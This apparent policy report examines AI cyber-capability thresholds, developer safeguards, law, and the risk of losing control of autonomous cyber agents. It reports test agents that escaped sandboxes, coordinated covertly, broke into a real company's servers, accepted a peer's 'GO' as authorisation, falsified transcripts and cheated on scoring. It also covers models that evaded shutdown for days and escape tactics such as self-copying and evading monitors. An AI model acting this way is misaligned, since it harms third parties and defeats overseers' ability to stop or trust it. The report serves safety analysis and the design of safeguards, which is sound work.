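A capability threshold consists of a defined ability, a test for it, and safeguards that must follow if a model passes the test. For example, a developer might choose the ability to take over a fully patched company network, test for it on a cyber range, and promise to release a model that succeeds only to customers with verified identities. Developers set thresholds early because a company with a finished model and waiting customers has a strong incentive to conclude that the model is safe.

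The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) compares capability thresholds with the alternatives. The forum is an industry body whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The computing power used to train a model is easy to measure but a poor guide to danger. A direct estimate of the risk would be better, but nobody can make one reliably. Capability thresholds are a compromise between the two.

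Most of the cyber thresholds set by Frontier Model Forum members are based on whether a model can help people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks, or whether it can carry out a whole attack without human help. Nearly every company also treats the discovery of zero-days as a major step. But the key terms are vague. The Forum admits that developers have to judge for themselves what counts as "significant" help, and that they haven't agreed on what counts as good security in a target.

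### Three developers compared

| Threshold | Ability | Safeguards required | Models judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Automates whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets", or automates finding and exploiting useful flaws | Enough to minimise the risk before release | Reached by GPT-5.3 Codex (February 2026), GPT-5.4 (March), GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna (September) |
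| OpenAI, Critical | Develops zero-day exploits for "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, or attacks hardened targets in new ways when given only a general goal | The same, but during development as well | Reached by GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) and GPT-6.2 Astra |
| Anthropic | No cyber threshold in its main safety policy as of August 2026 | None tied to a cyber threshold | None |
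| Google DeepMind, Cyber uplift level 1 | Helps with high-impact attacks enough to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale" | Enough to satisfy Google's own reviewers before general release | Not reached by Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) |

The safeguards in OpenAI's rows come from the 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*. The company is rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The dates for the first two High models come from AI Productivity's *GPT-5.4 System Card*.

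Anthropic's position is the oddest of the three. Its earlier policy listed cyber operations as an ability to investigate, and the Frontier Model Forum included that wording in its comparison on 13 February 2026. Eleven days later, Anthropic replaced that policy with its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an independent blog post about the company's report, notes that the new policy has no threshold for offensive cyber ability, even though cyber led to more of the changes in the report than any other subject. Anthropic covers cyber offence in a separate framework, published in December 2025 to comply with California law.

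Anthropic restricted its Mythos models to selected partners even without a threshold that required it to, arguably a stricter measure than any OpenAI had taken by then. But outsiders have no written rule to hold the company to if it relaxes the restriction. Anthropic (2026) calls its policy a "voluntary framework", and Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, describes flexibility as the new version's basic design principle. Even with a written rule, someone would need to check that the company follows it. A forum post, *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required*, accuses the company of failing to publish a discussion that its own policy required.

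Google's threshold is the hardest for outsiders to apply, because "severe scale" could mean many things. Google's judgement on Gemini 3 Pro is also a year old, and models have improved a great deal since.

### GPT-6 Astra, from first suspicion to release

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that its then-unreleased model Astra had reached the Critical level. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company paused any internal work with the model that did not meet stricter security rules. It had already stopped some training for two weeks because other OpenAI models had broken into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during a cyber test.

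OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra later scored 100% on ExploitBench, the set of 41 known browser flaws, but OpenAI suspected that the model remembered some of them. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then recalled a different published flaw and used that. OpenAI therefore built a new set from 20 flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra still did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it found and used two zero-days during the tests.

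OpenAI also tested Astra on software like the programs it uses to isolate its own models. Astra broke 10 of 22 targets, compared with one for Sol, and all but one of the flaws in that test were zero-days. The result matters for safety as well as for the rating, because developers rely on isolation to contain a dangerous model during tests.

The most important evidence came from tests against a widely used browser and an operating system. OpenAI's experts supervised the model, Astra, but gave it no ideas or directions. After 29 hours Astra had a working attack on the browser. The experts then found that the copy it had attacked lacked some of the usual protections, and Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. Within 12 hours it also found a way for an ordinary user of the operating system to take full control of the machine.

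Irregular, an outside tester, found that Astra solved 86 of its 226 challenges on real software and hardware, up from 34 for Sol, but none of the seven hardest.

OpenAI concluded that Astra was Critical. One browser and one operating system are not strictly "many" hardened systems, but Irregular's successes against phones and cloud databases make the conclusion more plausible. OpenAI chose the more cautious rating where the evidence was incomplete, which is how a threshold should be used. The rating did not delay the release for long, since OpenAI released Astra to the public 27 days after first raising the possibility that it was Critical.

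The safeguards had to cover both people misusing the model and the model attacking something without permission. To prevent misuse, OpenAI trained Astra to refuse harmful requests and added automatic systems that check conversations and block dangerous answers. It can also restrict or ban suspicious accounts. Without the other safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of a set of requests designed to get around refusals, compared with 59% for Sol. If the results were independent, someone who sent five such requests would have about a 36% chance of succeeding at least once, so the other safeguards matter. Four outside companies tried to defeat the whole system and found no method that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious bypass. OpenAI's own searches found some, which it says it has since addressed.

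A monitor guards against the second danger by reading the model's reasoning and actions, and it can pause the model's work. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that the internal version adds roughly 20% to the computing needed for whatever it monitors. The public version runs alongside the model instead of approving each step, so a harmful action can happen before the monitor intervenes, as OpenAI acknowledges.

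An internal safety group reviewed a fuller report on these safeguards and made a recommendation. OpenAI's leaders then decided that the safeguards were sufficient. Outsiders have only the public summary. There are good reasons to keep some details from attackers, but the company selling the product also decided whether it was safe enough to sell.

### Access for security professionals

Like the classifiers on Fable 5, OpenAI's safeguards hinder defenders. To address this, the company runs Trusted Access for Cyber, a programme in which organisations apply and individuals verify their identity. Members can use a less restricted setting called Daybreak Blue.

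The access setting makes a large difference to how many cyber requests Astra completes. With ordinary access, it completed 2.4% of requests to write an exploit that demonstrates a flaw, compared with 92% with Daybreak Blue. For simulated attacks that test an organisation's defences, the figure rose from 7.4% to 76.9%. Astra still fully completed only 3.5% of a broader set of advanced cyber requests, which OpenAI presents as a sign that the remaining limits work.

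Much of the protection therefore depends on checking people and securing their accounts. OpenAI requires extra account security for individual members and still monitors them. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that the safeguards might stop everyone else's legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to security.

### What the law adds

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, has the most concrete legal definition of catastrophic risk. It covers a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. The incident must also involve certain behaviour by the model, such as giving expert-level help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, escaping the control of its developer or user, or conducting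 a cyberattack with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision".

That last condition leaves a large gap. In the GTG-1002 espionage campaign, the AI did most of the work, but people made a few important decisions. If a similar campaign shut down a power grid and killed 100 people, the attack could still fall outside the cyber part of the definition if its operators had supervised the model closely enough.

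The figures are also far below the scale of the disasters Richard Posner had in mind. WannaCry and NotPetya each cost billions of dollars, so either might have qualified on damage alone, depending on how much of the loss counted as property damage. A lower figure makes sense for a law that mainly requires planning, since developers should prepare for attacks much less severe than the worst imaginable.

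SB 53 leaves the cyber threshold to the largest developers, who must publish how they define and test their own thresholds and follow what they publish. They must normally report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and a violation can cost up to $1 million. The law applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, so it would not cover a very capable model that needed less. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that OpenAI's framework for complying with the Californian and European rules uses the same figures of 50 deaths and $1 billion.

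The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI defines cyber risk more broadly. Developers can sign the code to show that they comply with the AI Act. Those that accept its safety chapter must assess whether their most capable models could enable large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks by making attacks easier for newcomers or more harmful. This definition has no minimum number of deaths and does not depend on how closely people supervise the model. These developers must also divide each risk into levels, as OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* does for cyber offence, but they set most of the levels themselves.

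Three proposals before Congress in December 2026 would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could evaluate AI models and block dangerous ones, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) from Transformer, a news site on AI policy. They are Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, which is still a discussion draft. None would override stronger state laws. The MONITOR Act would also require approval before the release of an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for unintended harm their models cause to third parties.

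The MONITOR Act would change the most for a model like Astra, because OpenAI could not have made the final decision itself. The SAFE AI Act goes further in some ways, but most of its measures would not start for 18 months, which is a long time at the rate models are improving.

### Ability and harm

A threshold measures what a model can do, but the harm also depends on who uses it, what they attack and how good the defences are. OpenAI's Critical level concerns hardened targets, while the systems most likely to fail are often poorly defended. Kimi K3, which completed no exploits on ExploitBench, is probably far from Critical. But anyone can download it, and it could be more dangerous than Astra to a small, weakly defended water company.

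Meserole (2026), the head of the Frontier Model Forum, told Congress in *The AI Security Landscape* that small operators in water, energy, healthcare and local government are especially exposed, because automation makes it worthwhile to attack victims that skilled attackers once ignored.

Developers do consider this problem. OpenAI looks at whole campaigns as well as single answers, and its scenarios for Astra include the disruption of industrial control systems and a multibillion-dollar intrusion into the financial system. It also considers both well-funded attackers and small groups. These scenarios help a developer choose safeguards, but they don't change the threshold, which is still based on hardened targets. A threshold for weak but essential targets would be a useful addition. For example, testers could check whether a beginner using the model could shut down a typical small water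 company for several days.

### Many small attacks

Suppose AI helps criminals attack 30,000 small businesses in a year, at an average cost of $50,000 each. The total is $1.5 billion, but no single attack comes close to SB 53's figure. A model could therefore do more damage through ordinary crime than through the one large attack that most thresholds describe.

The Frontier Model Forum lists this as an open question. Among its members, Meta had the clearest answer, a threshold for widespread economic damage through large-scale fraud. Other developers could reply, mostly correctly, that thousands of separate losses, however serious, are not a catastrophe, because insurers, banks and the police can respond to them while the rest of society carries on. But if the attacks hit hospitals, or victims that share a supplier, many small failures could add up to a large one, and a threshold designed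 around a single incident could miss it.

### Tests that stop being informative

Tests of AI models' cyber capability don't stay difficult for long. GPT-5 scored 27% on one of OpenAI's hacking exercises in August 2025, and another OpenAI model scored 76% three months later, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). By September 2026, OpenAI had retired the tests it used to identify models with High cyber capability, because scores were too close to the maximum to be useful.

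Once every new model passes a test, the test can no longer show that a model is below the next capability level. Developers then depend more on experts who spend days watching a model attack real software. This method gives better evidence, but it is slow, expensive and hard for anyone else to repeat. Testing can also cause harm, as the Hugging Face incident showed.

Meserole wants harder tests that reflect how real attackers work. He also argues that recent models should have surprised nobody, because their abilities followed a trend visible for almost two years. If so, developers can prepare safeguards before they need them. In late 2025 OpenAI was planning as though each new model could reach the High level, which seems the right response when tests lag behind models' abilities. Developers then have to show that a model is below a threshold.

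The companies' broader defence of releasing such models is that defenders need them first. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes the present as "a defender's window", a brief period in which AI can give defenders an advantage, and also calls on governments to impose safety and security requirements on developers. The argument about defenders supports early access for people who repair software, but it is a weaker reason for general release, because most of the public does not do that work.

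### When the customer is a government

Thresholds normally apply to a model regardless of who buys it, so Astra is still Critical when a defence ministry uses it, but many safeguards depend on the customer. OpenAI says trusted access is for "authorized defensive work", but one of the harms it wants to prevent is an action "against a live third-party target without explicit trusted-user authorization". Security testers need the exception for authorised actions so that they can attack a client's systems with permission. Read literally, the exception would also allow a trusted government user to authorise an attack on someone else's systems.

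Developers' terms for governments are more explicit that restrictions can vary. Anthropic's 2025 usage policy allows contracts that "tailor use restrictions to that customer's public mission and legal authorities" if the company considers the remaining safeguards adequate. In 2024, Anthropic had said that its ban on "malicious cyber operations" still applied to government customers. In its 2026 dispute with the Pentagon, it defended only two limits, neither of which concerned cyber operations.

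OpenAI published parts of its agreement with the Pentagon in February 2026. The agreement allows the Pentagon to use OpenAI's model "for all lawful purposes", but OpenAI says it keeps control over its technical safeguards. The agreement also bars the model from directing autonomous weapons where law or Pentagon policy requires human control. That clause may do little to restrict cyber agents, because the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons excludes them. In March, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that use by the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would require a separate change to the contract.

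The published thresholds also give little weight to states as attackers. The Frontier Model Forum found that developers' frameworks focus on beginners and generally don't discuss skilled, well-funded groups, even though these could do the most harm. It suggests that such groups may gain less from AI and be more mindful of international norms. The claim that they gain less is plausible for now, but the claim about norms is hard to reconcile with WannaCry and NotPetya, which Western governments blamed on states.

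A government with legal authority for an operation can reasonably ask for a model that doesn't refuse to carry it out. But that authority only addresses misuse. A model that attacks the wrong system is just as dangerous in a military network as anywhere else, and probably more so if someone has removed its refusals. Contracts with defence ministries and intelligence agencies should therefore keep the monitoring that can stop a model's unauthorised actions, even where they relax the rules on what it may help with. Agencies will object that a developer's staff could learn secrets from the monitor, or that a sudden pause could expose an operation. To reduce these risks, agencies could run the monitor on their own classified network, have cleared staff decide what happens after a pause, and give an independent inspector a record of every time the monitor stopped the model.

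## Could a military lose control of an autonomous cyber agent?

Operators lose control of an AI agent when it acts outside their intentions and they can't promptly stop it. A military could lose control of a cyber agent for days without noticing, roughly as OpenAI did in July 2026. Agents it was testing broke into another company's systems, and OpenAI didn't realise for more than a week. It could then shut them down because they ran on its own computers. A catastrophe would probably require an agent that copies itself onto other people's computers and survives there. Three developers disclosed break-ins by their models that summer, and none reported such an agent.

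### Dubber and Lazar's argument

Dubber and Lazar argue that a state could lose control of a cyber agent assembled from AI tools that mostly exist already. AI safety researchers have mostly worried instead about a future superintelligence, and military ethicists about armed robots.

Dubber and Lazar expect states to build agents that can attack another country's electricity, fuel and water, because threatening these services is a way to coerce it. An agent could also act as a "dead hand" that retaliates automatically if an enemy kills the leaders of the state that built it or cuts that state off from the internet. Dubber and Lazar think this would appeal to smaller states that can't afford nuclear weapons.

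The Volt Typhoon intrusions suggest that states are interested in critical infrastructure. But states use computer networks for spying far more often than for sabotage, and an agent built to spy would have no orders to shut down a power station. Losing control of it would be less dangerous than losing control of an agent built for sabotage, but not harmless, because a general-purpose model that can navigate a ministry's network can probably navigate a waterworks' network too.

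Dubber and Lazar also expect competition to push states into fielding agents before they finish testing them. This is plausible, since fear of falling behind is already one of the US Army's reasons for giving its agents more autonomy.

Dubber and Lazar liken losing control of a drone to an industrial accident, because the drone soon runs out of fuel or ammunition. A cyber agent needs neither and can copy itself, either because its designers wanted it to survive countermeasures or because copying helps it complete its task. It could also spread the parts of its model over many machines and replace any that defenders remove. Dubber and Lazar conclude that a failure could persist and spread, and that removing the agent might require rebuilding large parts of the world's telecommunications.

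An autonomous cyber agent that has spread to many machines could be hard to remove completely. Suppose it is on 100 machines and defenders have a 95% chance of finding each copy. If those chances are independent, the probability that they find every copy is 0.95^100, or about 0.6%.

However, a few surviving copies matter only if they can multiply. If each copy makes an average of 0.8 new ones before defenders remove it, 100 copies shrink to about 11 after ten rounds. If each makes 1.2, they grow to about 620. Defenders therefore have to remove copies faster than the agent makes them, but they don't have to find every copy at once. A patch for the vulnerability the agent usually exploits would slow its spread everywhere at the same time.

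### A forecast for 2028 to 2030

Researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, the think tank that proposed executive-level approval for high-risk military agents, examined the same danger in 2026. They define a highly autonomous cyber-capable agent as one that can plan and carry out long attacks on well-defended networks without continuous human oversight. It must be at least as capable as a criminal group with ten experienced hackers, up to $1 million and several months for an operation.

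Such an agent would rely on five tactics: running its own infrastructure, coordinating its copies, acquiring computing power and money, evading detection and shutdown, and improving its own abilities. A government's operators could handle some of these for an agent under their control, but an escaped agent would have to do all five itself. The researchers therefore consider loss of control unlikely with the earliest such agents and more speculative than deliberate misuse.

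They describe three ways in which operators could lose control:

- **Misalignment.** The agent pursues something other than what its operators intended. For example, an agent sent to disrupt a military network spreads to civilian systems and shuts down hospitals.
- **Sabotage.** An enemy manipulates the agent or takes over the channel through which it receives orders, then turns it against its owner.
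- **Cascading failures among agents.** Several agents work as designed but interact badly, much as automated trading programs did in the "flash crash" of 2010.

Their forecast extends two trends in the length of tasks that AI models can complete, measured by how long they take a human expert. METR, an American organisation that tests AI models, measured the trend for software engineering tasks, and the UK AI Security Institute measured it for cyber tasks. The researchers calculated when each trend would reach 192 hours, about a month of work.

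| | Software engineering | Cyber tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Task length at 50% success | 6 hours 34 minutes (December 2025) | 1 hour 20 minutes (about mid-2025) |
| Time for this length to double | 7 months | 8 months |
| Doublings needed to reach 192 hours | 4.9 | 7.2 |
| Expected date | Late 2028 | Spring 2030 |

The researchers call this a naive extrapolation. It assumes the trends continue and that succeeding half the time is enough. With an 80% success threshold, the software model managed only 55-minute tasks. At that threshold, with the same doubling time, it would reach month-long tasks in mid-2030 instead of late 2028. The tests also leave out some skills a long campaign needs, such as staying hidden for months.

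Progress on cyber tasks has probably been faster than the forecast assumed. The trend implied that models would manage tasks of about four hours by July 2026. By then, the best American models were completing The Last Ones, which takes an expert 20 hours, in most of their runs. Starting from 20 hours, the same doubling time moves the forecast date to autumn 2028. This check is rough because it relies on a single cyber range without defenders.

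### How OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face

ExploitGym is a set of 898 tasks in which an AI agent must exploit a flaw in a program and retrieve hidden text as proof. In July 2026, OpenAI set tens of thousands of agents to work on it. Most of the trouble came from an unreleased research model that the company had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. Some agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

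To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI switched off the filters that block dangerous requests from customers. It also didn't run the monitor that reads a model's reasoning and warns staff. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents were supposed to have no access to the internet or to each other, but they shared a service that supplied software packages and could reach the internet. The agents exploited flaws in that service to get online, and they also used it to exchange messages.

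OpenAI had several chances to notice the problem earlier. The dates come from the company's technical report.

| 2026 | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| 12–26 May | Leave each other notes during training, then reach the internet | A team notices, but the leaders who later handle the incident don't learn what it means |
| 26–27 June | Take control of the package service | Staff trace an alert to the test and let it continue |
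| 4–7 July | Overload the service until it fails | OpenAI repairs it and restarts the tests |
| 8–10 July | Get back online and find exposed Hugging Face passwords | OpenAI doesn't notice |
| 11–13 July | Break into Hugging Face | Hugging Face detects the intrusion and cuts off access |
| 19–20 July | Take control of an OpenAI research cluster | OpenAI notices, stops the test and makes the connection |

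Hugging Face runs a website where people share AI models and data. According to OpenAI, the agents ran their own code on 41 of its production servers, obtained passwords and some internal data, and downloaded four private collections of code. Hugging Face found no sign that they had changed its public models or data.

The agents were trying to cheat on the test. It included 198 tasks that no model had ever solved, some of which were probably impossible. OpenAI found that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, examined the agents' messages and reasoning at OpenAI's offices. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined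 the attack.

Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the answers without doing the tasks. But they assumed the scoring system would check how they got the answers, so they searched Hugging Face for clues about the scoring. OpenAI's version had no such check, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

The agents' written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack was outside their task. One paused because it had no authorisation to harm a real company. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as permission and continued. Some agents refused to take part, and a few destroyed data to stop others from moving private information.

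### The investigation

Hugging Face discovered the break-in with software that uses a language model to sort security alerts. The company told law enforcement and described the attack publicly on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that its staff tried to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events with commercial frontier models. The models' safeguards blocked the requests because the requests contained real attack material, and the safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker.

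The company switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that it ran on its own computers. This let it finish days' worth of analysis in hours and kept the stolen passwords in-house. It advises other organisations to choose and test such a model before they need one. Trusted-access programmes could also help, but only if investigators join them before an attack.

On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. The companies linked the attack to OpenAI's agents three days later, when OpenAI found Hugging Face passwords among files the agents had stored outside the company. Clement Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said he believed OpenAI had no malicious intent, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

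Shutting everything down took longer than stopping the test. On 19 July a separate experimental model regained control of the package service, using material left behind by earlier agents. The next day staff removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. By 23 July OpenAI believed it had shut down every version of the research model, but on 29 July it found another one still running. OpenAI needed ten days to find every running version of the model on its own computers, and a military would probably need longer to do the same on an enemy's.

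### Anthropic's and Meta's cases

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. It found that Claude models had broken into three organisations' real systems, beginning in April. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access. A misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the security company that ran the tests, had left the connection open. Two of the organisations had not noticed the break-ins until Anthropic contacted them, and Anthropic was still trying to reach the third.

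The three models reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. Opus 4.7 carried on. Mythos 5 correctly suspected that it was on the real internet, but then concluded that the environment was staged because the system date was 2026. It published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems, including one at a security company it had not known existed. A newer research model stopped once it recognised that its target was real. That last result is encouraging, but three unplanned cases are too few to show that newer models behave better.

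On 5 August Meta announced that one of its models had also hacked another company during a test. Irregular had again left an internet connection open by mistake, according to Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). Irregular said it was the same problem Anthropic had disclosed, and that the model had not escaped from a sandbox or done anything sophisticated. The Information reported from unnamed sources that the model, Muse Spark 1.1, had altered the victim's internal systems. WUWM (2026) reported that Meta declined to give more details.

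The Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) wrote to Meta that each company's models had gained internet access "without specific tasking direction". This fairly describes OpenAI's agents, which found their own way onto the internet, but it is misleading about the other two cases, in which people had left internet access open.

### Were these human failures?

Woodward and Rogoyski reject the idea that OpenAI's models "went rogue". The models had instructions to find complicated ways through a computer system, and people had switched off safeguards and failed to isolate the models. In their view, talk of machine intent distracts from those decisions. They add that regulators focus too much on the public release of models and too little on how organisations deploy and contain them.

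They are largely right about Anthropic and Meta. Anthropic itself called its case closer to an operational failure than a failure of the model's alignment. People at OpenAI also made serious mistakes, especially in restarting the tests on 7 July without understanding what the agents had been doing.

But Woodward and Rogoyski wrote before OpenAI and METR published their findings on 26 August, and human error doesn't fully explain those findings. Nobody told the agents to work together or attack Hugging Face, and many recognised that they shouldn't. OpenAI treats the incident as both misalignment and a failure of safeguards. It found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for probing their surroundings and using unauthorised ways to communicate.

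This matters more for a military than for a company running a test. Better containment would have stopped the July attack, but a military deliberately sends a cyber agent outside containment to act in an enemy's network. Safety there depends on whether the agent follows its orders and whether its operators can stop it.

The July case combined misalignment with a failure among many interacting agents. The false permission also suggests how sabotage might work. If an agent accepts a stranger's "GO" as an order, an enemy who can get a message to it may be able to give it orders too.

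### From intrusion to survival

OpenAI's agents got into systems they weren't supposed to access, but the model kept running on OpenAI's computers. To survive a shutdown, an agent would have to obtain a copy of its own weights and run it on computers its operators don't control. It would then have to replace copies as defenders removed them. OpenAI and Meta reported nothing of this kind, and Anthropic said its models had not copied themselves out or deliberately tried to escape.

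METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* calls a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission a "rogue deployment". METR concluded that agents inside AI companies could plausibly start a small one, but could not hide a large one from an active investigation or keep it running despite a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become much more plausible within months, so its conclusion may no longer hold.

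Before the July case, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy had imagined a similar escape in 2029. In its scenario, an American intelligence agency tests an agent with access to its own weights. The agent escapes through an unknown flaw, and staff notice many hours later. They spend weeks removing it, but months afterwards it appears to be attacking companies around the world. The real escape happened three years before the scenario's date and lasted longer before anyone understood it, but it ended because no copy had left.

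### Are agents too brittle?

Critics can object that an escaped agent would soon get stuck or give itself away, because AI agents fail when they meet something unexpected, especially if an enemy is misleading them. Dubber and Lazar reply that networks are easier for software to interpret than battlefields, because computers exchange clearly labelled messages. They also point out that WannaCry and NotPetya caused enormous damage without any ability to adapt.

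The events of 2026 strengthened this reply. OpenAI's agents worked for days, divided up tasks, and returned after staff had repaired the system they were using. They attacked Hugging Face because they misunderstood the scoring, and Mythos 5 did harm because it was wrong about the date. Brittleness may make an agent less useful to its operators without reliably making it safer for everyone else.

### Are large models too conspicuous and costly?

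Dubber and Lazar argue that copying a capable model might go unnoticed despite the size of its files, because thieves have often moved hundreds of gigabytes out of large companies without being detected in time. They also expect an agent to put its full model only on machines with spare computing power, such as neglected cryptocurrency farms, and leave small programs elsewhere.

Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, has 2.8 trillion parameters. If each takes up half a byte, the model fills about 1.4 terabytes and would take about three hours to copy over a connection of one gigabit per second. An attentive company might notice the transfer, but many companies would not.

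Running the model is harder than copying it. Few offices or water companies have even one of the 64 or more specialised chips that Moonshot recommends for Kimi K3. At an assumed rental price of $3 per chip per hour, running one copy on 64 chips would cost about $1.7 million a year. An agent could steal the money or the computing power, but owners tend to notice when expensive chips are busy or a large bill arrives. Splitting the model among ordinary computers would avoid the need for a data centre, but Dubber and Lazar concede that slow or unreliable connections would hurt its performance. They see this as an engineering problem that well-funded states could solve within a few years.

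The summer's incidents hardly tested this objection, because the developers or their contractors supplied the computing power. It remains the best reason to doubt that an escaped agent could soon cause a worldwide emergency. It will weaken as smaller models improve, and it hardly applies if the agent escapes into a military data centre full of suitable chips.

### Do militaries have stronger reasons to keep control?

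A stray agent could expose secret tools, end access that took years to gain, damage an ally's networks or cause an unwanted escalation. Commanders therefore have strong reasons to keep their agents under control, and they have more experience than most companies with dangerous equipment and clear chains of command. This seems to be the best objection to Dubber and Lazar's claim that states will field untested agents, but they don't address it directly.

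The July case suggests that having good reasons to keep control of an agent is not enough. OpenAI had a lot to lose, employed some of the world's best specialists and was running the agents on its own computers, yet it missed the warnings. A military might be more disciplined, but it would face two further difficulties.

Secrecy could make it harder for a military to trace an attack to its own agent. OpenAI identified its agents partly because the victim had published an account of the attack and the two companies could compare stolen passwords. If an intelligence agency's AI agent broke into a foreign company by mistake, the agency might be unable to ask that company anything without admitting to the operation, and the company would probably blame someone else.

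Some operators also have less reason to be careful. Contractors and proxy groups that work for states may test their agents less thoroughly. Dubber and Lazar advise governments not to give such agents to proxies, even when doing so would make an operation easier to deny. A government that built a "dead hand" would be giving up control on purpose.

For a disciplined military, then, the objection makes reckless use less likely but does little to rule out an accident.

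### Safeguards inside military agents

The most important safeguard is to keep the model's weights on the operator's own computers. The agent then sends what it finds to the model and receives instructions in return, so its operators can stop it by switching off the model. OpenAI was able to end the July activity because its agents worked this way. But spies prefer agents that communicate little, and a network cut off from the internet allows no communication, so some agents will carry a model with them. Such an agent should at least use a small model with narrow abilities and have no means of copying itself.

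Other safeguards would work as follows:

| Safeguard | How it would work | Maturity |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on access | Separate software blocks networks and actions outside the agent's orders | Established for an operator's own network, much harder on an enemy's |
| Monitoring | Another AI system reads the agent's reasoning and actions and can pause it | In use at AI companies, but needs a connection or a second model on site |
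| Verified orders | The agent accepts instructions only from its commander | Long established for ordinary software, unreliable for language models |
| Automatic expiry | The agent stops at a set time unless its commander renews the mission | Simple to build, but a capable agent might remove it |
| Emergency shutdown | A hidden command disables the agent | Unproven against an agent that resists |

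The institute's researchers consider many of these measures immature and want defence and intelligence agencies to fund more work on them. Each also creates problems. An enemy who discovers the emergency command can disable the agent at a critical moment, so operators will be tempted to leave the command out. An expiry date is more attractive because it doesn't require a signal, and an agent that stops too early usually does less harm than one that never stops.

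OpenAI has published some of the best evidence that safeguards help. In later tests, the instructions and software it uses for customers reduced more than 100-fold the models' tendency to attack systems outside their task. OpenAI also estimates that its current monitor would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. These figures may overstate how well the safeguards work, because OpenAI had improved the monitor with the incident in mind, and an enemy would try to defeat the monitor.

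A 100-fold reduction may also be less reassuring when agents cooperate. In the attack, a single agent found the first working Hugging Face passwords and shared them with all the others. However, if seven agents had joined instead of about 700, they might never have organised themselves.

METR also found that about 7% of the transcripts it examined contained falsified entries, because agents had learned to make it look as though they had run one command when they had run another. The examples were small tests meant to fool the scoring system, and METR saw no sign that the agents were trying to deceive people. Even so, a military that relies on records of an agent's actions needs to collect them where the agent can't change them.

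Before using such an agent abroad, a military could test these safeguards together on a closed network. One team would secretly change an agent so that it ignored its limits and tried to copy itself. A second team would have to notice the change, stop the agent and find every copy. Commanders would learn more from how long this took and how many copies the second team missed than from the agent's record of good behaviour. OpenAI now expects its staff to pause an activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. A military could set a similar time limit and keep an agent out of real operations until staff had repeatedly met that limit in these exercises.

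## Could AI-enabled cyber operations lead to war?

No known cyber operation has started a war between states, and governments have nearly always responded to such operations without using force. AI could weaken that pattern, mainly by making accidents and misreadings more likely during an existing crisis. The worst case is an intrusion into the networks that warn a country of nuclear attack and carry orders to its nuclear forces.

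### The record of restraint

*Expanding the Dyadic Cyber Incident and Campaign Dataset (DCID)* (Maness, Valeriano and colleagues, 2023) lists 429 cyber incidents between rival states from 2000 to 2020, most of them espionage. Modern War Institute's *Tracking Competition in Cyberspace* gives a slightly earlier count of 433 incidents, of which 61% were espionage and 28% were simple disruption.

Governments have used force against hackers at least twice. An American drone killed an Islamic State hacker in 2015, and in 2019 Israel bombed a building where Hamas hackers worked. But each government was already fighting the group it struck, neither group was a state, and neither strike widened the conflict. The dataset also leaves out operations that never became public, and it ends before AI agents could do much.

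Experiments support the same conclusion. In one, reported in 2018 by the political science blog The Monkey Cage, 800 people recruited online chose how to respond to a crisis. About 52% chose to de-escalate, 30% chose minor diplomatic or economic escalation, and 18% preferred escalatory offensive options. Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider found in 2019 that Americans support retaliation less after a cyberattack than after a physical attack with the same effects. *Responding to Uncertainty*, a later study of public opinion, notes that the reason for this difference is unclear.

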